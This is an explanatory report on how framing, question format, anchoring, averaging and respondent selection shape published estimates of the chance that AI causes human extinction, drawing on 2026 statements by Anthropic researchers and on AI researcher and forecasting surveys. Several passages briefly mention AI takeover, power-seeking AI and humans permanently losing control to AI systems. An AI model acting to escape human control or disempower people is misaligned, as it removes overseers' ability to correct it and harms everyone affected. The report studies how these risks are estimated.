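# How framing of catastrophic AI risk probabilities shapes public and policymaker judgment

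## What is an AI extinction probability, and what does it mean to frame one?

An AI extinction probability is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes that artificial intelligence will kill every human being, usually by some date. AI researchers have shared such numbers for years, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 one reached a mass audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend (alignment), wrote on the social network X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

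The post makes two kinds of claim. The first is a belief, stated as "we," that something "could" happen, with no probability attached. The second is a probability estimate that is Hubinger's alone. The estimate is a minimum, so both 11% and 60% would be consistent with it. It also has a time horizon, the period that a probability covers, which here ends around 2036.

Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after about four months there. Coxon had written that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His date was nearer than Hubinger's, and he gave no probability. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, then wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. The three agreed with one another but gave different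 time horizons, and Marks included a wider range of outcomes than the other two.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* collects conflicting responses to it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that an estimate of 10% seemed not unreasonable. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called such thinking a "doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's planned share offering paused until someone had investigated the claims.

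Elected politicians also split, only partly along party lines. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and the Democratic senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington "needs to wake up", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). On September 14, President Trump instead named himself the "Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported. Many people took the Anthropic post for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of the share offering, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found, while the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport read it as a threat and titled his reply *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is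 Not Okay*.

The number alone is unlikely to explain this response, since Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for years. Insiders had also resigned with similar warnings before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes the response mostly to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centers in the spring and left an audience ready to think badly of AI companies. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The speaker's position may also have mattered, as a safety lead still employed by the company. Because the speaker,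 timing and wording all differed from earlier warnings, measuring how much the wording contributed requires experiments in which researchers change only the wording.

### A number with no record behind it

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number from 0% to 100% for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. It is not a frequency measured by counting events.

Weather forecasts also depend partly on judgment, but they can be checked against a record. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should have rained on about 20 of them. If it rained on 80, the forecasts were too low. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political and economic experts in the same way, which had seldom been done, by having them define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this method is hard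 to apply to human extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no one would be left afterward to score the forecast.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives does little to show which extinction estimate was better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a probability of 10% and another gives it 1%. They therefore give survival probabilities of 90% and 99%. If humanity survives, an observer who initially trusted both equally should trust the second only slightly more, at about 52 to 48, because the second person's probability of survival was only 1.1 times the first's. Ten years of survival would be strong evidence against an extinction estimate of 99%, but it would barely distinguish between the estimates that most people in this debate give.

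The traditional way to define a subjective probability is with a bet. A person who gives rain tomorrow a 10% chance should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. In this simple form the bet fails for extinction, since no winner could collect. Anyone can still check whether a person's probabilities are consistent, without waiting for the outcome. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and a 5% chance by 2050 has made a mistake.

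People who give these probabilities often concede that they are rough. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates them "is really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes this remark alongside Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20%. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders tend to read the same number as they would a product's safety rating. This difference in interpretation is a large part of why framing matters here.

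People informally call such an estimate P(doom), after the notation P(A) in probability theory for the probability of an event A. The term began as a half-serious joke on online forums, especially LessWrong, where people interested in AI risk had gathered since the late 2000s, and it spread into the press in 2023. At the low end of estimates, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while at the high end the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts its probability at 99.99%. Estimates differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they mean different things by "doom".

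### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

People often use "extinction" to refer to any of three outcomes. Extinction itself means that humanity dies out. In an existential catastrophe, humanity either dies out or permanently loses control of its future, for example by living on under AI systems that people can never again overrule. A global catastrophe kills a large share of the world's population, and forecasters often set the threshold at 10%.

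Human extinction would be both an existential and a global catastrophe, so a person's probability for extinction cannot exceed their probability for either of the other two. Not every global catastrophe is existential, and not every existential catastrophe is global. For example, humanity could recover from a plague that killed a tenth of the population, which would still be a global catastrophe. A permanent AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if it caused no deaths.

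Public statements often mix these definitions. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, backed Coxon's warning but wrote of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", after which most people could die. That is an existential catastrophe and perhaps a global one, but it falls short of extinction, even though Chivers (2026) reported it under the title *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which matches none of the definitions. Comparing his 25% with Hubinger's "more than 10%" therefore doesn't show that Amodei is more worried.

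Clear definitions sometimes make it possible to tell a real disagreement from a verbal one. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. This is a lower threshold than extinction, and the forecast covers a longer period than Hubinger's. Since extinction would also count as such a catastrophe, Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of more than 10% for an event these forecasters put below 5%, so the disagreement is real. The project also forecasts much smaller losses, down to a thousand lives, which do leave a record that might help us learn about the larger risks.

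### Equal facts and different facts

A framing effect is a change in people's judgment caused by how a question or fact is presented. Researchers use the term for two rather different things.

Equivalence framing states the same fact in logically equal ways. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" can also be written as "a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" or "a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone by 2036". Small changes in wording can break the equivalence. "A 90% chance that humanity survives to 2036" is a stronger claim because it also covers other threats, such as nuclear war and asteroids. Converting a ten-year risk into a yearly one requires an extra assumption. A 10% risk over a decade equals about 1.05% a year if the danger is the same every year, but people who expect AI to become steadily more capable do not think it is.

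Emphasis framing means choosing which true aspects of an issue to stress. For example, two leaflets could support the same law requiring outside audits of powerful AI models, one by discussing extinction and the other by discussing lost jobs. Both could be accurate and still persuade different readers. This choice matters in American politics, where voters had come to dislike AI over jobs, power bills and data centers well before extinction became part of the debate. In one survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates.

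This distinction affects what we can conclude from a framing effect. When people judge "10%" and "1 in 10" differently, at least one of the judgments involves a mistake, because the facts are identical. (A partial defense is that listeners may take a speaker's choice of words as a hint, since someone who talks about the 90% chance that it won't happen probably means to reassure.) A reader who finds the extinction leaflet persuasive but not the jobs leaflet has made no such mistake, because the leaflets contain different information.

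Comparisons both restate a probability and add new material. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. "One in 10" only restates a percentage, but the airplane adds a standard for how much risk is tolerable. A subheading in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared Hubinger's number with the New York Jets' odds of reaching the football playoffs. A 10% chance is outrageous as a risk for an airplane but a long shot as a team's chance of making the playoffs.

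### Framing the question and framing the answer

Wording can affect both the person who estimates a probability and the audience that later receives the estimate. It can affect the estimator through elicitation, the procedure used to ask for a probability.

A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts shows how the wording of a question can affect the answer. The typical answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. When the question specified a human failure to control AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The second question describes only one of the ways the first outcome could happen, so its probability should be equal or lower. Different respondents answered the two questions, and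 chance may account for part of the gap. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to picture.

Framing the answer changes how people interpret an estimate, but not the estimate itself. Hubinger's "more than 10%" appeared as 10% the next day in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), and a writer could also have expressed it as odds, a phrase such as "a serious risk", or an airplane analogy. A careful journalist can correct a misleading presentation by going back to the original statement. But if the framing of the question raised or lowered the estimate, even accurate reporting will repeat the distortion.

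### Likelihood, worry, support, action

An experimenter who reports that some wording "raised concern about AI" may have measured judged likelihood, worry, support for a policy, or action. A frame can change one of these without changing the others. Judged likelihood is how probable people think the event is, often rated on a scale from 0 to 100. Worry is a feeling, which surveys usually record on a scale from "not at all" to "very". Support for a policy might mean favoring a pause or mandatory audits, while action includes signing a petition, giving money, calling a legislator or leaving a job. The common term "perceived risk" adds some confusion, because researchers use it for how likely, how severe or how worrying people judge a danger to be.

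Even people who work on AI risk may not worry in proportion to the probability they assign it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum essay by someone who works for an organization focused on AI safety, describes holding a P(doom) of 5% to 15% for some time without believing that any of the wilder outcomes would really happen, and becoming afraid only later. This is one person's recollection, but a survey that collected only percentages would miss this state of mind.

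People can also support action on AI without believing predictions of extinction. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, spoke to a senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still favored a select committee on AI, partly because it would spare their staff the work of learning the subject. A poll would need separate questions about the committee and extinction to record both the lawmaker's support and their skepticism.

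Action is the hardest of the four to change. In the days after Hubinger's post, dozens of members of Congress called for an urgent response, with proposals ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" in AI systems to a ban on superintelligence. But the House had only four working days left before the November election. Its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a data center bill, and Solender found no sign that they intended anything broader.

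## How much do people's estimates depend on the way they are asked?

The largest known effect of wording on an AI extinction estimate comes from a 2022 survey of 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Bridget Williams and the institute reported that the graduates' median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction through AI. Both figures lay between the medians of the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

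Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues then surveyed the same group again. They first showed people the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a given person at some point in life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked people to give the chance of each catastrophe by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI. Karger discusses the result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

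The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The difference would matter to a government that weighed risks by expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

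The ratio of the AI estimate to the estimate for all causes barely changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in the "1 in X" format. They seem to have had a fairly stable opinion about how AI compares with other dangers, but almost none about how large any of those dangers is.

### Format or examples?

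Karger and his colleagues changed three things between the two rounds. They replaced percentages with a "1 in X" blank, added the examples, and asked people who had already answered the question once and might have taken the repetition as a hint to reconsider. Any of these changes could have lowered the estimates, and we can't tell from the design how much each contributed.

The examples may have worked as anchors. An anchor is a number that people see before making an estimate and that pulls their estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. In the experiment that made the effect famous, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among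 participants who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Unlike the wheel, the graduates' list was informative, because it gave them a sense of how rare a 1-in-300,000 event is, but it also left them with very small numbers in mind.

The answer blank itself may also have affected people's estimates. One commenter on the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, pointed out that people see odds mostly for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages mostly for events like elections, where either result is quite possible. Tiny chances are also awkward to write as percentages, and few people would enter 0.0000033% to mean about 1 in 30 million.

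The range of answers offered also affects what people report. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose the top one. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", about 38% reported watching more than that. Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the scale was normal and placed themselves near it. Paul Slovic and John Monahan (1995) found that probability judgments are also affected. Judgments of how likely a psychiatric patient was to become violent depended heavily on the response scale, and were lower when the scale had finer steps among the small probabilities.

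Separating the effect of the format from that of the examples would take four random groups: percentages with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without them. The data from the graduates cover only two of these. In a later round, Karger's team removed the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples strongly affected at least those people's answers. Karger thinks they may have had little sense of small probabilities, or may have used the lowest number available to convey that the risk was very low. In the second case, the number would be closer to the words "very low" than to an estimate.

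Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed lower than 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was close. Both guesses used the "1 in X" format, so the change came from the example. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he did not know whether examples help on average.

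It is also unclear which of the graduates' answers, if either, expressed what they believed. Karger suspects that people who want to give a low probability often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and then, in Karger's paraphrase, answered "Maybe like 15%." She apparently meant this to be reassuring, but it is more than seven times the graduates' first median.

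A probability of 1 in 30 million has a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a very small estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%. The chance of error alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate. Hardly anyone can be 99.9% sure of an argument about the future of AI, so 1 in 30 million is hard to defend as a considered belief, though this doesn't show that 2% is correct.

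Researchers can test several question formats on low-probability events whose rates they already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, and then use the most accurate format to ask about extinction. The institute listed this among five topics for further research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov leads a large experiment of this kind. By September 2024, a few hundred people had given forecasts. Some formats were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. The institute had not yet tried the list of examples on experts or superforecasters.

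### A part larger than the whole

Many of the AI extinction estimates in circulation come from AI researchers, especially from the surveys Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts since 2016. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave a higher estimate when asked about loss of control than when asked about AI in general, but only about 150 people answered each question. In the fall of 2023, the group repeated both questions in a much larger survey and added a third. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues.

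These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024, and in July 2025 Grace told a reader in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* to expect the results soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, which she posted on the group's blog on October 31, 2025, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers. More than half of its respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that result is a policy preference and can't replace a probability estimate.

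All three 2023 questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the time limit, and each respondent saw only one. The shares in the last column come from the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
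|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In 2023, respondents again gave a higher median estimate for loss of control than for AI advances in general, even though the general category includes loss of control. Chance was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when the groups were small, but it is a poor one for 2023. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points that year, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 such surveys.

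Tversky and Kahneman (1983) had found the same pattern in forecasts of natural disasters. They asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked others for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical answer was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake, which is easier to imagine but less likely.

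Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) later developed support theory, a general account of such judgments. According to the theory, people judge an event's probability from its description, and a description that lists the ways the event could happen brings to mind more reasons to expect it. They called listing these ways "unpacking". In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the US was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and the averages added up to 73%. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" also unpacks the danger a little, because it suggests how the disaster might come about, whereas "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a way themselves.

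Dividing a disaster into steps that must all occur tends to lower people's estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of six premises. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every additional premise lowers the result. Someone who never goes above 90% will arrive at 53% or less after six steps, even if all six seem obvious. But using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true, which makes the product a lower bound. His own overall estimate was more than 10% by 2070.

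Much of the difference between the 5% and 10% medians in the AI Impacts survey comes from rounding. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) examined the probabilities that older Americans gave in a long-running national survey and found that most were multiples of 5 or 10. When people answer this way, a median tends to stay on one round number and then jump to the next. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers gave 10% or more when asked about AI advances in general, and 51% did when asked about loss of control. That four-point difference moved the share past one half, so the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about a fifth.

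Rounding also hides most of the effect of the 100-year limit. The median stayed at 5%, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, and the mean fell by almost two points. These are still small changes for a phrase that excludes everything after 2123. The similar answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, since someone could believe that AI will either destroy humanity within a century or never do so. Many respondents may also have been thinking of roughly the next hundred years without being prompted.

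Almost every respondent also answered a question that produced a further inconsistency. Grace and her colleagues asked them to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Most people would count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, so this category is at least as broad as the one in the extinction questions. The question also assumes the kind of AI most likely to cause such an outcome. The mean should therefore have been higher than the 16.2% for future AI advances, but it was little more than half that. Respondents asked only about extinction focus entirely on it, while those given five outcomes are reminded that the other four need some probability too.

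The choice between these formats also affects the apparent trend. From 2022 to 2023, the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment through AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have cited the same survey to report either that AI researchers had become a third less pessimistic or that their views had hardly changed.

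Some respondents may also type "50" because they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) found more answers of 50% when people could write in any number than when they marked a scale with the numbers printed on it. If one respondent in ten used 50% to mean "I don't know", those answers would contribute five percentage points to the mean. It is unknown how many AI researchers did so. The problem also affects people who interpret someone else's probabilities. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that this use of 50% was less of a problem when they presented probabilities as numbers, with or without words, than when they used words alone. One precaution is to define the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, told respondents that 50% means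 an event is equally likely to occur or not.

### When machines will outperform people

Wording has a larger effect on the dates AI researchers give for the arrival of advanced AI. These dates matter for estimates of the chance of extinction by a given year, because AI that arrives earlier has more time to cause a disaster before then.

Grace and her colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another 774 respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the two dates were 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

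Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. A person who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would actually replace people, although the question asked only when it would be feasible. The gap therefore cannot all be attributed to framing, because the two groups may have thought they were being asked about different events.

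The effect of a second change is harder to explain away because the event was identical in both versions of the question. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, such as the chance that machines can do every task within 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in either format. But the fixed-years group put the 50% chance at 34 years, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group.

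One possible reason is that respondents hesitate to give a high probability when asked how likely something unprecedented is within 10 years. When asked instead how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance, they may easily think of 10 or 20. Grace and her colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. The well-known date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 from one format and about 2057 from the other.

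*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two approaches with 1,147 participants and 36 questions about various quantities. In its simulations, fixed probabilities needed fewer questions to identify skilled forecasters, which is a reason to prefer that format when choosing forecasters. But a format can rank people well and still shift all their answers in one direction, so this result does not show that 17 years was a better forecast than 34.

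Format has a larger effect than the change that attracted most attention in the 2023 results, a combined date 13 years closer than in 2022. That change is still meaningful because AI Impacts used the same mix of formats in both years. Even the fixed-years answer of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. Comparisons over time can remain valid even when the format makes individual dates unreliable, as long as the researchers keep the questions the same.

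### Are the experts anchored too?

Anchoring may also affect experts. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament received background material on AI that included seven earlier forecasts of catastrophe. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' final median for extinction was 3%. A skeptic could argue that these experts knew no more about the true probability than the college graduates did, and that they stayed close to the number they had seen most often.

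The list cannot be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had the same material and ended below 0.5%. The experts' median also started at 6%, when they answered in private, and fell during the tournament, moving further from the cluster at 5%. Little in the superforecasters' record so far suggests that they resist anchors better than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 near-term questions with answers by mid-2025.

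An anchor can also hold estimates down. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the most extreme respectable opinion and were reluctant to exceed it. The 10% figure came from Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, and from Carlsmith.

A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected examples of rare events to affect experts less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold would still be large. If examples lowered the experts' estimate of 3% by a factor of 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

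AI Impacts did not give its respondents a list of forecasts. Its invitation linked to earlier surveys, but the linked pages did not give extinction any prominence. Grace and her colleagues still acknowledge in their paper that something similar to the graduates' drop might apply "at some scale" to AI researchers, though technical training might reduce it. In the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, Grace discusses whether people who say 5% mean a much smaller chance. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big issue and gives several reasons.

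Her first reason is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would round it to 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. This is convincing if the respondent starts with a tiny number, but many people may start with only a feeling that extinction is unlikely. The graduates' median for extinction from all causes was itself 5%, and it fell to 1 in 15 million a little later. They probably didn't reach that 5% by rounding up a tiny number.

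Her argument from the rest of the distribution is stronger. If people who answered 5% meant something minuscule, the many answers of 10% and 50% also need explaining. It would be strange if all of these were confused attempts to enter tiny chances, and just as strange if the true distribution had many answers above 10% but hardly any around 5%. Some people who answered 50% may have meant "I don't know", but that cannot account for everyone who gave 10% or more, who made up between 41% and 51% of respondents to the three extinction questions.

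Grace also writes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the sharp drop in estimates only once. A year earlier, though, Karger had described the round without the rarest examples, in which several people again followed the list, although the team and the public sample were the same. Grace adds that even if the effect proved widespread, the lower answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. The argument in *Probing the Improbable* supports her, since almost nobody has grounds for the confidence that an estimate of 1 in 30 million requires.

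Grace's last reason is that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If seeing examples of rare events lowered estimates for good, these people would have come across such examples and cut their numbers. Researchers who had thought little or very little about it also gave a median of 5%, which is evidence that a worried minority did not produce the figure. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, because a person can read about AI risk for years without practicing on small probabilities, and will see published estimates of 5% and 10% along the way. Grace's reasons make it very hard to believe that AI researchers who say 5% mean 1 in millions, but a tenfold error, which would turn 5% into 0.5%, is much harder to rule out.

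## How does a survey result change on its way to a headline?

A survey of AI risk can produce thousands of answers, but a headline has room for one number. Someone has to decide how to average the answers, whose answers to collect and how much of the question to repeat. Each decision can make the published number several times larger or smaller, even if respondents' views stay the same.

### One number from many answers

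Suppose five researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 13.2%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. Forecasters also use the geometric mean of odds, which here gives a probability of about 3.5%.

To calculate the geometric mean of the odds, each probability p is converted to odds, p/(1 − p). A 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, because the event has one chance of happening for every nine of not happening. The five answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% become 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to about 16.9 million, and the fifth root of that is 1 to 27.9, which is a probability of 1 in 28.9, or 3.5%.

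The three averages react differently when one of the five people gives a more extreme answer:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest falls to 1 in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean suits someone who thinks each of the five researchers is equally likely to be right and wants an overall probability, for example to estimate expected deaths. It depends heavily on the highest answers. In the first row, the 50% answer makes up three-quarters of the total.

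The median is better for a claim about what researchers typically think, because no single respondent can move it far. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. If the two people above the middle both switched to 99%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of odds gives weight to differences between small probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which hardly affect the arithmetic mean. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, which isn't true of the arithmetic mean. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested a version of this average on geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament and found it more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Unlike questions about extinction, those questions had answers the researchers could check, so the result doesn't show which average is best for extinction forecasts.

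A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Of the 163 people who forecast AI extinction by 2100 in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, seven answered exactly 0%. Dropping those seven gives a usable result but removes the most skeptical people in the group. Even without the zeros, the choice of average mattered a great deal. When the forecasts are expressed as a risk per year, their mean is about 22 times their geometric mean.

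AI Impacts' 2023 survey included a general question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A journalist could accurately report either number as the average view of AI researchers, but neither shows how much the researchers disagreed. According to Grace and colleagues' report on the survey, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

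One remedy is to publish the range of forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends charts that shade the middle half of the individual forecasts, instead of showing a random selection of them as earlier charts did. The paper is about when advanced AI will arrive, but its advice applies equally well to forecasts of extinction risk.

Some critics think no average is worth publishing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that combining expert predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. Averaging can cancel individual errors, though it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. Grace and her colleagues point out that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields. But errors cancel only if people make different ones, and researchers who have read the same few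 estimates may make the same error.

Even so, an inaccurate average can be informative about the respondents. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. A survey can refute that assumption even if its respondents are poor forecasters.

### Who answered

The choice of respondents can matter more than the choice of average. When three groups in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally.

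A headline that cites "experts" leaves out part of how the group was selected. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ideas from those meetings may have raised the experts' estimates, or the experts may have attended because they were already worried. About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

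People in the same group also disagreed widely. Shendruk notes that answers ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. Among all participants who gave a number above zero, the 5th percentile forecast was about 1 in a million and the 95th percentile forecast was about 37%. The eightfold difference between the expert and superforecaster medians is small by comparison.

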